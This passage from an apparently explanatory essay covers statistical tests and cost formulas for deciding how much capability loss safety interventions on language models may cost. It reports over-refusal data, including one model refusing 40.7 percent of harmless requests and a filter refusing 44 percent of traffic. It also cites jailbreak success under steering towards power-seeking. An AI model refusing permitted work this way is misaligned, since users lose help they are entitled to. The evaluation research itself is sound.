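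In the earlier example of a compressed model, 30 of 1,000 answers flipped from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. Fifty-five coin tosses produce at least 30 heads about 30 percent of the time, so the test detects no loss. The measured loss is (b − c) ÷ N, or 0.5 points, where N is the number of questions. If p is the share of answers that flip, the standard error is approximately

√(p ÷ N),

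or 0.74 points here. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of 1.7 points. With that example's baseline of 60 percent, a 99 percent retention rule allows a loss of only 0.6, and this test is far too small to show that the model meets it.

Kübler and colleagues applied their test to six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total (20,282 for the largest model). They combined the benchmarks by pooling all the flips, by looking for the most significant drop on any one benchmark, and by merging the separate probabilities. The last two columns of the table extend their results to a non-inferiority test at 99 percent retention, which allows a loss of 0.42 points for the 8B model and 0.57 for the 70B.

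| Llama model and change | Measured loss (points) | Answers flipped | Tests that detected a loss | Upper bound on loss | 99% retention shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 8-bit floating point | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0 of 3 | 0.27 | Yes |
| 8B, 8-bit weights only | 0.11 | 4.5% | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 8B, 8-bit attention | 0.79 | 9.0% | 3 of 3 | 1.10 | No |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | 3 of 3 | 2.10 | No |
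| 70B, 8-bit attention | 0.29 | 4.2% | 2 of 3 | 0.53 | Yes |

Two of these models are detectably worse than their originals, but their losses are small enough to meet the 99 percent limit. The 8-bit attention version of the 8B model would pass the informal rule of "within 2 percent", although its loss is almost certainly real and the data can't rule out a loss of more than a point.

The test that looks for the most significant drop suits safety interventions, whose side effects may fall on one kind of request. The researchers also suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip, to save computation, but this suits safety interventions less well. When they ran the baseline model ten times on a large benchmark, with some randomness in the model's answers, it answered nearly half of the questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. Removing those questions makes sense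 for quantization, which mostly disturbs uncertain answers. But a safety intervention can make a model refuse questions that it used to answer correctly every time, and the shortened benchmark would omit them.

### What 1,000 questions can establish

Suppose a baseline model scores 0.68, Llama's score on TriviaQA before pruning, and an altered model flips 8 percent of the answers on 1,000 questions. The standard error is √(0.08 ÷ 1,000), or 0.89 percentage points, and the one-sided 95 percent allowance is 1.645 times that, about 1.5 points. The altered model passes if its measured loss plus 1.5 points is below the limit.

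| Limit | Points allowed | Result needed on 1,000 questions | Questions for an 80% chance of passing if the true loss is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% retention | 0.68 | A gain of more than 0.8 | 10,700 |
| One percentage point | 1 | A gain of more than 0.5 | 4,950 |
| 95% retention | 3.4 | A loss below 1.9 | 430 |
| 90% retention | 6.8 | A loss below 5.3 | 110 |

A researcher therefore can't certify a one-point limit with this test even if the measured loss is zero. The test can certify the 95 percent limit, but a measured loss of 2 or 3 points would fail even though it is below 3.4. The FDA normally requires a stricter allowance of 1.96 standard errors, and the measured loss would then have to be below about 1.6 points.

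Comparing the models question by question makes the allowance much smaller. If the researcher treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the allowance would be 3.4 points, and even a measured loss of zero would narrowly fail the 95 percent limit.

The last column comes from a formula that Singh gives for the number of questions needed at a margin m:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)² × p) ÷ m².

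Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. A true loss of half the margin has the same effect, because only the other half is left to allow for random error. Singh presents the formula as one for an equivalence test, which must also rule out a gain larger than the margin. The formula gives too few questions for that test, with about a 60 percent chance of passing instead of 80.

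The allowance depends as much on the share of flips as on the number of questions, and 8 percent is an assumption. That share is typical of the 8-bit versions of Llama 8B that Kübler and colleagues tested, but a pruned and retrained Llama in the same study flipped 21 percent. At that rate, the allowance on 1,000 questions rises to 2.4 points, and the measured loss would have to be below 1.0 point to meet the 95 percent limit. From public records of compressed models, Singh estimates that a 2-point margin typically requires 2,164 questions on MMLU and 749 on GPQA, whose widely used Diamond version has only 198.

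Tests of agents, which carry out long tasks, are often even smaller. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a paper on agents that must follow set policies, declared a margin of 0.10 in advance and then ran six versions of its comparison on the same 15 tasks. In four of the six, the interval was too wide to show non-inferiority. The researchers left the question unresolved rather than presenting this as evidence of no loss, and estimated that they would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

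### A limit derived from costs

To derive a limit, researchers can compare the harm that an intervention prevents with the value that it destroys. Let

- h be the share of requests that are harmful
- H be the harm done by fulfilling one of them
- r be the fraction of this harm that the intervention prevents
- V be the value of answering one harmless request
- l be the fraction of that value lost.

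Assume for simplicity that the baseline model fulfils every request. Per request, the intervention prevents hHr of harm on average and destroys (1 − h)Vl of value. It pays when hHr is greater than (1 − h)Vl, which means

l < hHr ÷ ((1 − h)V).

The table assumes that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the intervention prevents 90 percent of the harm.

| Harm of one fulfilled request, relative to the value of one harmless answer | Largest loss worth accepting |
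|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | Any loss |

No single percentage fits all of these rows. A limit of 5 percent is the break-even point only if one fulfilled harmful request does about 560 times as much harm as one harmless answer does good. That limit would be much too loose for a filter against mild insults and much too strict for one that prevents serious help with a biological weapon. In the last row, the harm is so large that switching the model off would be better than running it unprotected.

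The limit also rises and falls with r, which a retention rule ignores. Among the methods that Si and colleagues compared, preference training cut unsafe responses by about 25 percent and answers to harmless prompts by 1.3 percent. Pruning in steps cut them by 95 and 30 percent. With one harmful request in 10,000, preference training would pay once H exceeded about 510 times V, and pruning would become the better choice above about 4,200. A 95 percent limit on harmless answers would accept preference training and reject pruning whatever the harm. (The harmless prompts in that study resembled harmful ones, so both losses would be smaller in ordinary traffic.)

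Researchers have to measure r and l separately, because one is a poor predictor of the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models. One model refused 40.7 percent of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7 percent of harmful ones.

Medical statisticians also reason in reverse, inferring from people's choices how they weigh two harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. At that risk he accepts four unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so he must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A developer's tolerance threshold likewise implies a ratio of H to V, and stating that ratio would make the threshold easier to criticize.

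### Steering, where gains and losses grow at different rates

The formula gives the largest loss worth accepting, but a smaller loss may be a better choice. This is easiest to see with steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations as the model runs, to push it towards or away from some behaviour. The developer can multiply the vector by any strength s.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive bounds on both effects. They score behaviour from −1 (always misaligned) to 1 (always aligned) and show that it is at least

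tanh(a × s + b),

where b depends on the unsteered model's score and a on how well the vector separates aligned from misaligned answers. Unless the model starts out almost completely misaligned, this rises roughly in a straight line at first and then levels off near 1.

Helpfulness is the probability of answering an ordinary question correctly. If P is that probability without steering, then with high probability the steered model's helpfulness is at most

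P ÷ (P + (1 − P) × c × (1 + k × s²)),

where c and k are constants that depend on the model and the question. Near zero, the loss in this formula grows with the square of the strength. For a question that has nothing to do with the behaviour, the vector acts like random noise on the scores of the possible answers. The model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function, so the wrong answers that the noise raises gain more than the others lose. That imbalance is tiny for a weak push but grows quickly.

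The theorems assume, chiefly, that the vector separates good answers from bad ones and affects unrelated answers randomly. The second theorem also gives only an upper bound on helpfulness, so the true loss could be larger than the formula suggests. The evidence that weak steering reduces helpfulness only slightly therefore comes mainly from experiments. In Llama 2 13B models, the researchers found the predicted shapes for harmful and racist behaviour, for MMLU questions on subjects such as international law, and for programming problems. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive, with a loss of helpfulness they describe as not too great. With their fitted constants, c = 0.5 and P = 0.6, the upper bound falls by 8 to 25 percent at that strength, which might well fail a 90 percent rule.

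To combine this with the cost formula, suppose that each unit of strength prevents another 20 percent of the harm, while the loss is 1 percent times the square of the strength. As before, one request in 10,000 is harmful.

| H relative to V | Best strength | Harm prevented | Loss at the best strength | Loss at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20% | 1% | 4% |
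| 2,000 | 2 | 40% | 4% | 16% |

Doubling the harm quadruples the loss worth accepting. The loss that maximizes net benefit is a quarter of the break-even loss, so a developer who keeps strengthening the intervention until the loss reaches break-even gives up the whole net benefit.

The shape of the curve depends on the method as well as the model. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the loss to activations moving outside the range the model learned to handle in training. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that ordinary steering of Llama-3.1-8B at high strengths reduced average usefulness to near zero for two behaviours, while a modified method kept usefulness fairly stable with only a slightly weaker steering effect. A limit based on the first method would allow losses that the second method avoids.

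Developers still choose steering strength largely by trial and error, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a more disciplined search for the setting that changes behaviour most while keeping capability loss within a limit. The researchers then freeze that setting and test it on new data, as a non-inferiority test also requires.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, set explicit tolerances and report what happens when they change one. They start from the finding that steering a model towards an unrelated trait, such as self-awareness, can make it easier to jailbreak. Their method removes one direction from the steering vector, chosen to restore refusals of harmful requests as far as possible while limiting both how far the output departs from the original steered model's and how much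 refusals of harmless requests increase. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B steered towards seeking power, with all changes relative to the unsteered model.

| Tolerance for changing the steering effect | Attack success (points) | Steering effect (0–10 scale) | Harmless requests refused (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steering | +9.85 | +1.64 | +0.4 |
| 0.001 | −2.74 | +1.52 | −0.2 |
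| 0.005 | −3.36 | +0.98 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | −4.00 | +0.65 | 0.0 |

The strictest tolerance removed all of the added risk and kept 93 percent of the steering effect. Loosening it to 0.01 reduced attack success by only another 1.3 points and kept 40 percent of the effect. The tolerance limits the difference between two probability distributions. Readers used to compression papers might mistake 0.01 for a one percent loss, but nobody could have guessed the practical loss from the number alone.

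Li and Kasneci also report that, for a Llama model steered to accept correction, removing both limits lowered attack success by a further 2.3 points but raised refusals of harmless requests by 52 points. Under the assumptions above, removing the limits would be worthwhile only if fulfilling one harmful request did about 230,000 times as much harm as answering a harmless one does good.

They measured general ability but set no tolerance for its loss. Their correction changed scores little compared with ordinary steering. Compared with the unsteered model, however, Llama's school mathematics score fell by between 3.9 and 7.2 points from a baseline of 81.9, and most of these results would have failed a 95 percent limit.

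### Objections to the cost formula

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody knows H, the average harm from fulfilling a request for weapons help. Suppose that one in a million requests to a chatbot seeks help with a chemical weapon, that a filter stops 95 percent of these, and that a harmless answer is worth ten cents. Anthropic's 2025 prototype, which refused 44 percent of traffic, would be worth using if H exceeded about $46,000. If an attack would cost a billion dollars and one fulfilled request in 10,000 led to one, H would be $100,000 and the prototype would be worth using, but at one in 100,000, H would be $10,000 and it would not. No one can estimate that probability to within a factor of ten. The 2026 filter, which refused 0.05 percent, would be worth using if H exceeded about $53, so the formula gives a clear answer for it despite the uncertainty.

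The average also hides how much of the risk comes from unlikely outcomes. If there is a 99 percent chance that H is 10 times V and a 1 percent chance that it is 100,000 times V, the average is about 1,010 times V. With the earlier figures for h and r, the formula then allows a loss of 9 percent, almost entirely because of the unlikely case. Some people would refuse to trade a small chance of catastrophe against everyday convenience at any exchange rate. They could first require a minimum level of protection and then choose the intervention that meets it with the smallest loss. Others would object that, with a large enough H, the formula justifies almost any restriction, including one that barely works.

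A filter that stops 95 percent of attempts stops only 36 percent of attackers who each try 20 times, if the attempts succeed or fail independently. An r measured on single prompts would then make the filter look far more valuable against determined attackers than it is.

The people who choose the limit may also bear little of the harm. A company loses customers when its chatbot refuses harmless requests, while most of the harm from an attack falls on the victims. If the company expects to bear 1 percent of H through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, the largest capability loss it will accept is a hundredth of what the formula gives for society. Competition makes this worse because customers who leave for a less careful rival send their requests there, including the harmful ones.

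### The case for a fixed convention

With a fixed limit, people don't have to argue about H. Anyone can check whether a model kept 95 percent of its score, and readers can compare methods that met the same limit, as in MLPerf.

A fixed limit is also harder to adjust after the results are in. A team that had lost 8 percent of its model's usefulness could always find a value of H that justified the loss, and few readers could prove the value wrong. Even honest researchers can reinterpret their plans. Singh registered a 2-point margin before the audit of compression claims, with an extra clause for claims that stated their own margin. Different readings of that clause and another ruling changed the number of claims with too few questions from one to five, then to four, then back to one. Singh reports each step, which was possible only because the plan was written down.

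Drug regulators have used fixed limits too. From the 1990s, most companies comparing antibiotics for US approval used a standard scale. It allowed success rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points when the better drug succeeded in 70 to 79 percent of patients. The scale was easy to apply, but if most patients would have recovered without treatment, 20 points could exceed the drug's entire benefit. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) now requires companies to justify each limit on clinical and statistical grounds, and says that no rule can cover all clinical situations.

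Researchers can keep a conventional limit for comparison and also report what readers need to set their own limits. If a paper reports the measured loss, its upper bound and the fraction of harm prevented, a hospital, a bank and a regulator can each set a limit using their own estimate of H.
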